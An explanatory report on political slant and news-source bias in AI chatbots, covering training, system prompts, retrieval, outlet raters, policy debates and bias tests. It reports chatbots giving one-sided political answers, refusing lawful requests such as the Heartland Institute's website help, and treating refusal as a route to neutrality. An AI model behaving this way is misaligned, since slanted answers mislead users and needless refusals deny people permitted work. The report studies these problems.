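# Political slant and news-source bias in AI chatbots, and how developers and regulators have responded

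## How a chatbot comes to judge news outlets and political claims

People now use AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to follow the news and ask about politics. A chatbot has a political slant if its answers systematically tend to favour one political side in content, wording or emphasis. It has a source preference if it tends to treat some news outlets as more reliable than others, cite them more often or rank them higher, whether or not the outlets deserve it. Both are now subjects of public dispute. In 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission, the country's consumer-protection agency, proposed that steering a chatbot ideologically without disclosing it should count as deceiving customers.

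A chatbot is built on a large language model, a program that produces text a fragment at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Any judgement of a newspaper or politician in its answers comes from this same process, since the model has no separate component for making one. Many people have influenced that process by the time the chatbot gives an answer.

Suppose a US state passes a law in October 2026 that requires photo identification at the polls and cuts early voting from fourteen days to ten. A user gives a chatbot a news story about the law and types "summarise this article about a new voting law".

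### What training leaves in the model

Before the request arrives, the developer has trained the model to predict text, using an enormous amount of it. Anthropic (2026) describes the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning text that other models generated. The company also filters the mix by removing duplicates and running classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories.

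Slant could come from the mix of text a chatbot is trained on. If most of the training text about voter-identification laws comes from their opponents, the model will tend to use the opponents' vocabulary when it writes about such laws, such as "voter suppression" rather than the supporters' "election integrity". A preference for certain news outlets could come from what people have written about them in encyclopedia entries, media criticism and forum posts. Filters that keep "good" text and drop "bad" text also reflect someone's judgment of quality. Outsiders can't check any of this directly because the training mix is proprietary.

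In the next stage, preference training, people or other models compare candidate answers, and the model is trained towards the kind they rate highly. For example, two summaries of the voting-law story might both be accurate, but one opens with the sponsors' reasons and the other with the critics' warnings. If graders prefer the same kind of opening across thousands of such comparisons, the model learns to write that way. The preference might come from the graders' politics or from the written guidance they work from.

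OpenAI publishes some of that guidance in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The October 2025 version forbids the assistant to steer users towards any agenda of its own (OpenAI, 2025). The assistant should answer factual questions with evidence from "reliable sources". On contested moral questions, it should give context and the main views without taking a stance. Where views differ, it should give each one attention according to how widely people accept it and how much evidence supports it.

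OpenAI's standard is sensible, but it leaves a lot to judgement. Most articles about voting laws mix factual questions, such as whether requiring photo identification lowers turnout, with partly moral ones, such as whether a state should require it. The standard also calls for attention in proportion to a view's acceptance and evidence, so a reader who expects equal time will see slant in an answer that meets it exactly.

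A written standard doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the document aims to be roughly zero to three months ahead of what the models actually do, and that training can teach behaviour that contradicts it. A model can also produce the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a situation it hasn't met. For instance, it might learn to balance arguments about taxes without learning to balance arguments in general. Experiments are needed to determine which of the two training stages contributes more to slant.

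### What the developer adds before the conversation starts

Claude's apps start every conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request, as Anthropic's *System prompts* explains. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the full text of one, dated 1 September 2026. It includes rules on even-handedness, which means answering opposing political requests with equal quality, depth and willingness. If a user asks Claude to argue for a position, it should give the best case the position's defenders would make, then close with opposing views or disputes about the facts. Claude should be cautious about offering its own opinions on contested political topics, and it may decline to give a one-word verdict on a contested issue or figure.

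The system prompt's rules hardly matter for a plain summary, but they matter a good deal if the user's next message is "now write an op-ed supporting the law". Anthropic gave Sonnet 5.5 the same political requests with and without the system prompt and had another Claude model grade the answers. The answers acknowledged other points of view 60.2% of the time with the system prompt and 41.4% without it. A finding about "Claude" or "ChatGPT" may therefore be a finding about a particular set of instructions, and a test run through a developer's interface can miss what ordinary users see.

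Other companies also build products on these models and write their own system prompts. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) give the order of authority that the company adopted for instructions in September 2025: root, system, developer, user, guideline. Instructions at earlier levels override those at later ones. The objectivity rule is at the user level, so a company building on the model can explicitly turn it off. In one OpenAI example, a developer has the chatbot answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know. OpenAI is stricter with its own products and has pledged never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. The pledge covers only deliberate use of system messages, so a slant introduced accidentally during training would not break it.

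### Which pages come in

If the user pasted the whole article, the chatbot may be able to answer from that text alone. If the user sent a link, or then asks whether the law will survive in court, the chatbot has to go to the web. This step is called retrieval. The software sends a query to a search engine, gets back a ranked list of pages, and gives the model the text of some of them.

A chatbot can come to favor certain news sources at several stages of a search. The search engine ranks some outlets above others. Some publishers block automated readers or put their stories behind a paywall, so their reporting never reaches the model. The model then uses some of the pages it receives and ignores others. The wording of the query can introduce slant even before the results arrive, since a search for "voter suppression law" and a search for "election security law" will turn up different articles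 about the same statute.

Outsiders can see very little of this. For each current model, Anthropic publishes a prompt that it uses in some chats with web search turned off, but it does not publish the versions it uses with web search turned on. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from the published text, and the model described further blocks of instructions, including guidelines for web search and citation. A model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence about their details, though this one fits with Anthropic's statement that other versions exist. If the description is right, the public can't read the instructions most likely to affect which newspapers Claude cites.

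### What can stop the answer

A chatbot may refuse all or part of a request for reasons unrelated to politics. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic bars Claude from reproducing all or part of a passage from a book or article. Claude may summarize the voting-law story but may not repeat its second paragraph word for word. After refusing such a request once, it should keep refusing reworded versions of the request for the rest of the conversation. A user could mistake this for hostility to the newspaper. Willison suspects that a lawsuit prompted the rule, since it appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic over song lyrics.

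Classifiers can also affect a chatbot's answers during a conversation. When one is triggered, Anthropic may insert a reminder for the model, and its current list includes an "ethics" reminder and an "ip" reminder (presumably for intellectual property). This could create slant that nobody at the company intended. If the language typical of one side's articles triggers a classifier more often than the other side's, that side's readers will get more hesitant answers. OpenAI's Model Spec describes refusing to discuss a polarising topic as "itself a form of agenda", because silence favours the status quo.

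### The knowledge cutoff

The example law passed in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model has no training data, of June 2026. Of anything later it has only what retrieval or the user supplies. (Developers sometimes give two dates, the end of the training data and an earlier date up to which the model's knowledge is reliable. For Fable 5.1, Willison notes, both are June 2026.)

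When the user pastes in the story with web search off, nothing in the model's training data confirms it, and much may count against it, such as thousands of pages describing the state's old rules. The user asked only for a summary, and the article is enough for that. But the model may respond with a dismissal, an answer that engages with a text or event but wrongly calls it false, satire or propaganda. This can happen because, without a search, the model may be unable to tell a real event after its cutoff from a competent hoax. Anthropic tells Claude neither to confirm nor to deny claims about events after the cutoff that it cannot check, and to suggest a web search. OpenAI revised its guidance on false or unsupported premises in August 2026, according to its release notes.

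A chatbot's training cutoff is politically neutral, but it may distort the chatbot's judgment of news about some governments more than others. When a government does surprising things after the cutoff, the chatbot is more likely to judge true stories about them implausible.

Developers can fill gaps in a model's knowledge by writing recent events into the system prompt. Willison (2026) quotes an example from Claude Opus 5. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls. In the prompt, Anthropic describes these events, states that Claude knows of them only from this notice, and instructs it to confirm them, give no opinion on the controls, and look for newer information where it can. Even with these careful instructions, when search is off, the model's only information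 about this political dispute comes from Anthropic, which is a party to it.

### Four things people call bias

Complaints about "biased" chatbots mix up at least four problems. The voting-law request can produce any one of them without the other three.

| Problem | What the chatbot does |
| --- | --- |
| Slant | Gives both provisions correctly, then spends four sentences on opponents' warnings and half a sentence on the sponsors' reasons, though the article gave them equal room |
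| Source preference | Writes a fair and accurate summary; when the user asks for more coverage, it cites national newspapers and skips the local paper that followed the bill from the start |
| Factual error | Writes a balanced summary that has early voting falling to twelve days |
| Uneven refusal | Writes a good op-ed for the law, and declines to write one against it |

News coverage can be slanted without containing factual errors. According to the *About* page of Media Bias Detector, a University of Pennsylvania project that tracks news coverage, most of what mainstream publishers print would pass a fact check, yet it is "trivially easy" to mislead a reader by stressing some facts, playing down others, or quoting one side more than the other. A chatbot's summary can mislead in the same ways.

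One answer is enough to establish a factual error, but slant, source preference and uneven refusal are patterns that a single bad answer can't prove. Researchers therefore often use paired prompts, which are identical except that they take opposite political sides. Anthropic runs 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics and reports separate scores for even-handedness, acknowledging other views and refusals. One score can improve while another declines. Through the developer interface, Sonnet 5.5 was more even-handed than its predecessor but slightly less likely to acknowledge other views.

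Unlike other forms of bias, a preference for certain sources may be justified. A chatbot that trusted every website equally would be useless for news. To call a preference unfair, a critic needs an independent measure of how much trust each outlet deserves, and most people use outside raters for this.

### What the raters measure

A reliability rating is a score that an outside organisation gives a news outlet for its accuracy and editorial practice. NewsGuard, a company that employs journalists to rate outlets, scores sites from 0 to 100 on nine pass-fail criteria. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria* assigns 22 points for not publishing false or egregiously misleading content, 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly, 12.5 each for correcting errors and for handling the difference between news and opinion, and 10 for honest headlines. The other 25 points are for transparency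 about owners, advertising, editors and authors. NewsGuard checks factual claims in opinion pieces but does not mark an outlet down for its opinions. A site with an open political agenda can pass the news-and-opinion criterion if it discloses that agenda prominently.

The weights can produce odd results. A site that failed the two most heavily weighted criteria and passed everything else would score 60, which NewsGuard labels "Credible with Exceptions". An accurate site with honest headlines that never ran corrections, blurred news with opinion and disclosed nothing about itself would score 50, and NewsGuard would label it unreliable. Real sites are rarely so lopsided, but the score measures professional practice as well as truth. This is one reason small, highly partisan sites score badly. They tend to lack the editorial and transparency practices that NewsGuard rewards, according to a researcher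 quoted by the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna.

The website Media Bias/Fact Check lists 9,850 live sources, according to its *About This Data*. Reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full stories per outlet, and the primary editor has the final say on ratings. The site's *Methodology* describes two main scales. The first rates political lean from −10 (left) to +10 (right), with economic and social positions making up 70% of the score. The second rates factual reporting from 0 (best) to 10 (worst), based on failed fact checks (40%), sourcing (25%), transparency (25%) and one-sidedness (10%).

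It also publishes a "credibility" rating that combines the two. An outlet earns up to four points for factual reporting, up to three for being close to the political centre, and the rest for traffic and age. If two small, new websites are both rated "High" for factual reporting, the centrist one gets six points and counts as highly credible, while one rated "Left" or "Right" gets four and counts as medium. Using this rating to test whether a chatbot treats partisan outlets fairly partly assumes the answer, because the rating already scores outlets lower for being partisan.

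AllSides, a US company, rates news sources only on their political lean. It declines to score accuracy or credibility because, in its words, "we're not a Ministry of Truth". Its ratings combine reviews by politically balanced panels with surveys in which people judge content without knowing the source, and they cover over 2,400 sources, according to AllSides' *Media Bias* page. Ad Fontes Media, another rater, scores bias and reliability separately. Its *FactCheck.org Bias and Reliability* gives the fact-checking site −1.77 for bias, on a scale from −42 (left) to +42 (right), and 46.28 out of 64 for reliability, where anything above 36 is generally good.

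All of these ratings involve judgment, and politicians have fought over them, especially NewsGuard's. The ratings also measure different things. A chatbot could cite mostly outlets that NewsGuard scores as highly reliable, while AllSides places most of the same outlets on the left. A critic who reports only the lean would then be accurate, as would a defender who reports only the reliability scores.

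## Four views of what is wrong and who should act

People who accept the same ratings and test results can still disagree about what is wrong with chatbots and who should fix it. Most of the public argument draws on four positions, which overlap in places. People who share a position often want different remedies.

### Chatbots hide a left-wing slant

Many American conservatives argue that chatbots lean left, that users take them as neutral, and that the companies don't correct that impression. Most of these critics conclude that the government should act.

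The Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative group that monitors the press, stresses how much users trust chatbots. Its free-speech project, MRC Free Speech America (2026), draws on interviews that the Center for News, Technology & Innovation held with more than 50 regular AI users in the United States and India. The interviewees tended to trust chatbots and distrust the news media. MRC attributes this view to a majority of users in the two countries, which so few interviews can't establish, and suggests that users "do not recognize the slant" in what they read. There is some evidence that users are wary. A Fox News story on MRC's work cites a Pew Research Center finding that about half of adults who get news from chatbots say they at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate. But someone who notices a wrong date can still miss a loaded word, so this finding doesn't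 show whether users recognize slant.

Fox News asked three chatbots for the latest on Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine, soon after it had reported crude posts from his deleted Reddit account. Gemini listed four favourable developments before vaguely mentioning his "past online footprint". ChatGPT mentioned the old posts, but mainly as material for Republican attack ads. Claude left out the recent controversies. The complaint is that such answers give voters too good an impression of the candidate. But Fox was partly objecting that the chatbots had overlooked its own reporting, and it describes no matching test with a Republican, so readers cannot tell whether the answers were politically slanted or the chatbots were slow to retrieve recent news.

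The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former officials of the first Trump administration, makes a fuller case in *AI Transparency* (Burtell and Mahmood, 2026). The paper cites research in which 23 of 24 models came out left of centre across 11 political quizzes. The makers of the other model had deliberately tuned it to lean right. In other research the paper cites, models rated right-leaning outlets as less reliable than left-leaning ones even where fact-checkers scored them about the same, and right-leaning outlets made up less than 1% of the models' news citations.

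Some of Burtell and Mahmood's other evidence is weaker. A Google model fabricated criminal allegations against Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator. That was a serious error, but it shows slant only if models make up such allegations against Republicans more often than against Democrats. In April 2025 the investor Paul Graham suggested that OpenAI bias its model towards "better policies", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied, "thanks for the feature request; we'll do it". The exchange reads more like a joke than like evidence that executives bias their models on purpose, which is how Burtell and Mahmood treat it.

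Their argument doesn't need intent, however. They say bias can also enter through Wikipedia articles in the training data or through the contractors who grade answers. Their remedy is disclosure. The government, they write, "should not dictate where AI companies set the ideological dial", but the public should know where it is. They want Congress to pass laws that would:

- require the largest developers to publish a "system specification" that covers a model's training objectives, intended values, policies for different kinds of content, known limitations and later modifications
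- require developers to publish safety plans that name the risks they have found, including risks to children, and what they have done about them
- require developers to publish how they test their models and what they found, including results on truth-seeking and ideological neutrality
- require developers to disclose critical safety and security incidents
- protect employees who report violations.

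They would also have the executive branch use its purchasing power to get the specifications, safety plans and test results disclosed. Customers could then leave a company whose aims they disliked, and people suing a developer could compare its practices with those of the rest of the industry.

The test results would probably reveal more about slant than the specifications, which describe only what a company intends. Burtell and Mahmood acknowledge that OpenAI and Anthropic already publish specifications, but say they lack the detail outsiders need to check whether the models follow them. They also name training data as one source of bias and say companies should disclose where it comes from, but none of their five proposals clearly requires this.

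Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a think tank that disputes mainstream climate science, worries more about who can use chatbots than about how they word their answers. Writing in The Blaze after Claude refused to help with his institute's website, he compares AI companies to a power company that cuts off a newspaper because of its politics. He accepts refusals to help with fraud or violence, but thinks lawful groups should get the same help whatever their views. The comparison is weakened by the fact that a group turned away by one AI company can try another, which electricity customers can rarely do. Kendal asks companies to commit to neutrality and open access, but does not propose a law.

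Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wants to use an existing law, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, and Ferguson invited the public to describe "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". The FTC reasons that companies have led customers to expect the most accurate answers their systems can give, and that customers have no reason to suspect an undisclosed ideological aim. Steering a chatbot towards such an aim may therefore deceive them and violate Section 5. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the FTC accepts that a user may want entertainment rather than accuracy. The FTC objects to a "hidden agenda", and a company could comply by disclosing its aims clearly enough.

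### Chatbots rely on sources they should not trust

NewsGuard is more concerned about the sources chatbots use than about political slant in their answers. It argues that chatbots with web access draw on propaganda outlets and content farms, and often present them alongside credible outlets without giving users a way to tell them apart. It therefore thinks chatbots should judge outlets more strictly and show users the result. In May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) upgraded its browser extension to display its scores beside the sources ChatGPT and Gemini cite. Matt Skibinski, the company's chief operating officer, argues that a citation helps users only if they can tell whether the source deserves trust.

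NewsGuard worries most about sites built to look respectable. An article in Lawfare gives the examples of the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post", which sound like local newspapers but are fronts for Russian propaganda. Domestic political activists use the same trick, and NewsGuard promises that its own chatbot will exclude sites that pose as local news while activists "on one side or the other" secretly fund them. If NewsGuard is right, fixing the model's own slant wouldn't be enough, since an even-handed model that relied on such a site would pass the site's slant on to the user.

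NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* traces the problem to developers' efforts to make chatbots more willing to answer questions about the news. A chatbot that declines to discuss a breaking story can't repeat a falsehood about it. If it searches the web and answers instead, propagandists can reach its users by publishing on obscure sites.

Public broadcasters also object that chatbots distort good reporting. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) coordinated a study, led by the BBC, in which 22 broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers about the news. EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that 45% of the answers misrepresented the news. The answers date from around June 2025, and developers have since replaced most of the models. Liz Corbin, the EBU's director of news, complains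 in FIPP's *Join the call for truth in AI with FACTS IN : FACTS OUT* that the industry "is not making that a priority". In a toolkit that accompanies the study, the EBU and BBC list both an over-confident tone and refusing to answer legitimate news questions as faults.

The people who hold this view have money at stake. NewsGuard charges $4.95 a month for its browser extension. In June 2026 it launched a rival chatbot, at $6 a month, that uses only the 12,000 sources NewsGuard rates as reliable, out of more than 36,000 it has rated (NewsGuard 2026). Publishers receive half the revenue when the chatbot cites them. The broadcasters want payment too. The first two principles that EBU (2025) promotes are that AI companies need permission to use news content and that they must fairly recognise its value. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, from Germany's international broadcaster DW, calls for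 regulation and a share of the returns for creators.

Their findings may still be right, but tests by people with nothing to sell deserve more weight. NPR, the US public radio network, worked with two NewsGuard researchers to write 30 questions around false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had promoted, and put them to popular chatbots and the largest search engines. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots did "surprisingly well", which is awkward for NewsGuard's sales pitch. The AI summaries above search results may warrant more caution, depending on the product.

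NewsGuard's remedy is close to what MRC sees as the problem. MRC calls the outlets that AI news products already favour "untrustworthy elitist media sources", and a chatbot that followed a rater more strictly might cite even fewer conservative outlets. The dispute reached court in February 2026, when NewsGuard (2026) sued the FTC, arguing that Ferguson was using the agency's powers to censor ratings that he considers biased against conservative publications.

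That dispute doesn't divide along party lines. NewsGuard's co-founder Gordon Crovitz is a former publisher of the *Wall Street Journal* who long wrote conservative opinion columns, and the libertarian magazine *Reason* is a partner in NewsGuard's chatbot. In *A First Amendment Win*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the FTC's later decision to withdraw its demand for information from NewsGuard. A related condition that the FTC placed on a merger by the advertising group Omnicom remains in force.

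### Officials who police opinions are the greater danger

Civil-liberties groups can oppose the FTC's proposal without deciding whether chatbots lean. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital-rights groups, argue that federal officials may not correct the balance of views in AI systems even if it is skewed. (EFF is the Electronic Frontier Foundation.)

The groups argue that developers have to decide which kinds of answers a model is rewarded for, so there is no untouched, neutral version that an official could order a company to restore. An official who enforces "accuracy" in political answers must therefore supply a standard, and that standard will change with whoever holds office. A future FTC could use the same power over what chatbots tell people about climate science, vaccine safety or American history. The groups ask what people would think of an agency that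 made a newspaper either change its editorial practices or carry a prominent disclaimer that the agency found adequate.

This argument is weaker for factual answers. An official can check whether a law cuts early voting to ten days or twelve without relying on ideology. The groups accept that individual facts in an answer can be right or wrong, but see no clear way to apply "accuracy" to a model's behaviour as a whole.

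Neither the ACLU nor TechFreedom wants to leave AI unregulated. The ACLU (2026) distinguishes speech from conduct. It compares a developer's rules about content, tone and sources to a social network's moderation policy, which the First Amendment protects, but it supports laws against discrimination by AI systems that screen job applicants or tenants. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, accept that the FTC could act against a chatbot that recommends a product because of a hidden financial interest. But they argue that the FTC can't decide whether a company has kept a promise of objectivity without judging the content of the answers. In 2004 the FTC's chairman gave much the same reason for declining to investigate whether Fox News' slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive.

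Mike Masnick argues more bluntly, in Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026), that "accuracy" is a cover for punishing answers that the president's supporters dislike. The three digital-rights groups point out that President Trump ordered the FTC to issue the statement, and that he named "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the ideas he objected to in an earlier order on the models the government buys. This history is good evidence of what the administration wants, but it can't show how the FTC would decide a particular case.

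Opposition to the FTC's plan extends well beyond the left. Cato Institute's *Public Comment re* (2026), from a libertarian think tank, accuses the agency of making itself an "arbiter of truth". It also points to a warning that Apple News received from the agency in February 2026 over which stories it carried, which rested on much the same reasoning. WLF's *In re Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), from the pro-business Washington Legal Foundation, also asks the agency to withdraw the statement. The International Center for Law & Economics wants the FTC to revise the statement substantially and explain how the First Amendment limits enforcement. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, had earlier written to AI companies that the president's order on government purchasing interfered with private speech.

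This position offers little to users whom a slanted chatbot has misled. The digital-rights groups would rely on users' judgement, competition enforcement against dominant companies, and narrower disclosure rules that are more likely to be upheld in court.

### Full neutrality is unattainable, so measure the slant and reduce it

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* agrees with conservatives that most mainstream chatbots lean left, but argues that no one could make them neutral. It cites Stanford researchers who argue that training data always contains some bias, that users bring political cues into a conversation, and that even a moderate position is a political one. Training chatbots to be more conservative would therefore replace one slant with another. Brookings recommends that developers recruit graders with more varied politics, test models on political prompts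 before release, and disclose the models' limitations. It also wants the industry to agree on a shared test that outsiders can run.

Brookings has good reason to ask for a shared test. In its own trials, Grok had moved clearly to the right on one political quiz, but a different quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Companies' own figures don't settle much either, partly because a company that grades its own product has a reason to find improvement. MRC Free Speech America (2025) reports OpenAI's announcement that its newest model had reduced political bias by 30%, and that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of it. MRC responded with its own studies, which found plenty of bias. Brookings notes that OpenAI gave little detail on how it wrote its test prompts and no way to reproduce the work.

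Some academics add that people should avoid chatbots for certain purposes, however well developers tune them. Stephanie Brandl says in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) that all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when her team asked them who to vote for. She considers them "problematic" for political advice around an election. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan, quoted in Hindi's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), draws attention to the decisions companies make.

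OpenAI and Anthropic treat slant as a matter of degree by publishing scores for it, while Google told Fox News that Gemini "is designed to offer neutral responses" that favour no ideology or candidate. Brookings thinks no company can deliver such neutrality.

A company could do very little about slant and use the excuse that nobody can remove it entirely, which may be true. Users reasonably expect fewer factual errors even though nobody can remove all of those either. The harder problem is that people who want less slant disagree about how to get it. The Stanford researchers suggest refusing political queries as one way to approximate neutrality, and Brookings counts such refusals as a safeguard. OpenAI, in its guidance, treats refusing to discuss a polarising topic as an agenda in itself, and Kendal saw a refusal as the harm itself.

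The people who share this view are also wary of officials. Another Brookings article says that the Trump administration's demand for "objective" models sounds like "top-down censorship". Disclosure has wider support than any other remedy, since AFPI, Brookings and the digital-rights groups all favour some form of it, though they would disagree about the details. Joel Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Releases New Report on AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* that legislatures have a strong constitutional basis for transparency rules, especially to protect children. The ACLU objects to the FTC's version because a disclosure would have to be prominent enough to change what consumers expect, and the FTC would decide whether it was.

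### Where the four views part

These disagreements turn on six questions, most of which evidence can at least partly answer.

1. **Do chatbots' answers lean to one side?** The conservative case needs them to. Much of its evidence comes from political quizzes, which few people give to a chatbot, so it matters whether the lean also appears in ordinary requests. The civil-liberties case would stand either way.
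2. **Do chatbots treat news outlets unequally, and do they have good reason to?** A low share of conservative citations could reflect prejudice, real differences in reliability, or which publishers let chatbots read their pages.
3. **Are refusals systematic?** The Heartland Institute's experience shows that a chatbot can refuse a lawful request on political grounds. It doesn't show how often this happens, or whether groups on the left meet the same treatment.
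4. **Does slant change what people think?** If readers shrug it off, hidden slant is a smaller problem than AFPI fears. If a short conversation can shift votes, leaving the matter to users and the market becomes harder to defend.
5. **Can developers build a neutral chatbot?** Kendal asks for one and Brookings thinks it impossible. Much depends on the definition. Equal treatment of opposing requests is a far more modest goal than having no viewpoint at all.
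6. **Can the law reach slant, and should it?** A disclosure rule might survive in court and still tell users nothing useful. A ban on hidden steering might help them and still violate the First Amendment.

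## Do chatbot answers lean to one political side?

Most leading chatbots lean left on US politics in most tests, but how far they lean is much less certain. In a Washington Post test published in June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-wing arguments in 80% of its answers. A few weeks later, researchers in Sweden gave OpenAI's current chat model thousands of writing tasks, and it mostly produced neutral text. Both results can be right because the tests measured different things.

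Researchers mostly test for political slant in four ways. They give chatbots political quizzes, ask ordinary people to rate the answers, classify the essays and posts chatbots write on request, or compare the answers chatbots give to paired prompts.

### Quizzes written for people

Much of the early evidence, including the finding that 23 of 24 models came out left of centre, comes from quizzes designed for people. The best known is the Political Compass Test, a web quiz of 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents pick one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Weighted sums of the answers give two scores, one from economic left to right and one from libertarian to authoritarian.

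Brookings gave this quiz and a shorter one from the Pew Research Center to seven chatbots. The researchers opened a new chat for each question, told the chatbot to choose a listed answer, and asked again up to five times if it declined. They asked every question three times and scored the most frequent answer. Apart from Grok, whose result was split, the mainstream chatbots that answered scored on the left. Gemini never answered, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused or said it was picking an option arbitrarily, so the researchers could learn almost nothing about either from the quizzes.

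Brookings also tested two chatbots from conservative social networks. Gab's Arya scored at the far right on both quizzes, though its answers to 42.5% of the questions changed between repetitions. Truth Social's Truth Search scored on the left on both quizzes, even though it cited only a few outlets, all of them conservative.

Political quizzes that force a chatbot to pick an option often record a choice it wouldn't otherwise have made. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier papers that had used the Political Compass test on language models, 10 of which forced the model to pick an option. When the team put the same questions to ten models without forcing them to choose, four never gave a usable answer, and the most compliant model gave one about three times in four. Most of the unusable answers that the team examined gave arguments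 for both sides.

Small changes in wording also affected the results. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion of each proposition, instead of asking how it "perceives" the proposition, moved the model further across the chart than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. When the team asked for a blog post or opinion piece with a clear stance, GPT-3.5 and a model from the French company Mistral switched from agreeing to disagreeing on about a third of the propositions. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any of them, which suggests that the multiple-choice format encourages agreement.

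The critique did not make the lean disappear. Both models stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. Later work has the same pattern, with a fairly stable direction and an unstable size:

- *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) covers eight models from Google and Alibaba, 14 languages and 300 versions of the quiz set-up. Most models leaned libertarian-left on average, but instructions, language and answer format all moved them. The quiz's scoring also places a model that gives degenerate answers near the centre, so a malfunctioning model can look moderate.
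- *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) replaces the Political Compass with political questions from the World Values Survey, an academic survey. Its eleven models still leaned left, but the Political Compass had exaggerated the lean for some of them.

Forced-choice tests can also turn small preferences into large gaps. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Western Politics*, gave six models pairs of sentences that differed only in the party or leader named, and asked which was more "logically plausible". The Democrats received 600 positive associations and the Republicans 48. A model that only slightly favours one name may still choose it every time, so the count shows how consistent the preference is but little about how strong it is.

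It's also unclear whether a quiz score predicts how a model behaves on other tasks. Sakhawat (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found no significant relationship between a model's quiz position and the errors it made when classifying political text. Röttger and colleagues had recommended testing models on what people use them for, trying many wordings, and limiting conclusions to the setting tested. OpenAI made a similar criticism of quizzes when it introduced its own test. Much of the research since then has used human raters or realistic requests.

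### Asking readers

Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers for slant (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*).

On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in models from seven. Respondents rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted, followed by those from Elon Musk's xAI. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. On average, respondents' ratings of the Google and DeepSeek models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

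The Democrats' ratings are the best evidence here because Democrats had no obvious reason to see a left-wing slant that wasn't there, whereas Republicans might call any unwelcome answer slanted. In one answer that respondents rated as left-leaning, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolishing the death penalty because executions rule out second chances, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence.

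Hall acknowledges that the method is limited because people can mistake an accurate answer for a slanted one or judge a false one to be neutral. Readers also can't easily notice when an answer leaves out a relevant argument they have never heard. The survey was too expensive to repeat for each new model, and most of the models in it are now out of date.

### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

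In June 2026 the Washington Post put the Stanford questions to six newer models (Schaul 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). It ran the models through the developers' interfaces, with a system prompt that called for answers of at most 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. The Stanford study had used the same prompt but allowed longer answers. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the full results, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies several of the model versions.

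| Model | Only left | Only right | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

GPT-5.5 endorsed abolishing the electoral college, raising taxes on the wealthy and adopting single-payer healthcare. The Post asked every question five times and the results stayed fairly stable, so the answers weren't due to chance. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings, and Google said it couldn't replicate Gemini's few one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that Claude usually has more room for context.

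Grok gave only two more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones, and with 30 questions, each answer counts for about three percentage points. Mediaite describes Grok and Gemini as "by far the most balanced", but Grok presented both sides less often than Claude or even Arya did. Some of its one-sided answers leaned left and others leaned right, so someone who asks it a single question could still get a one-sided answer.

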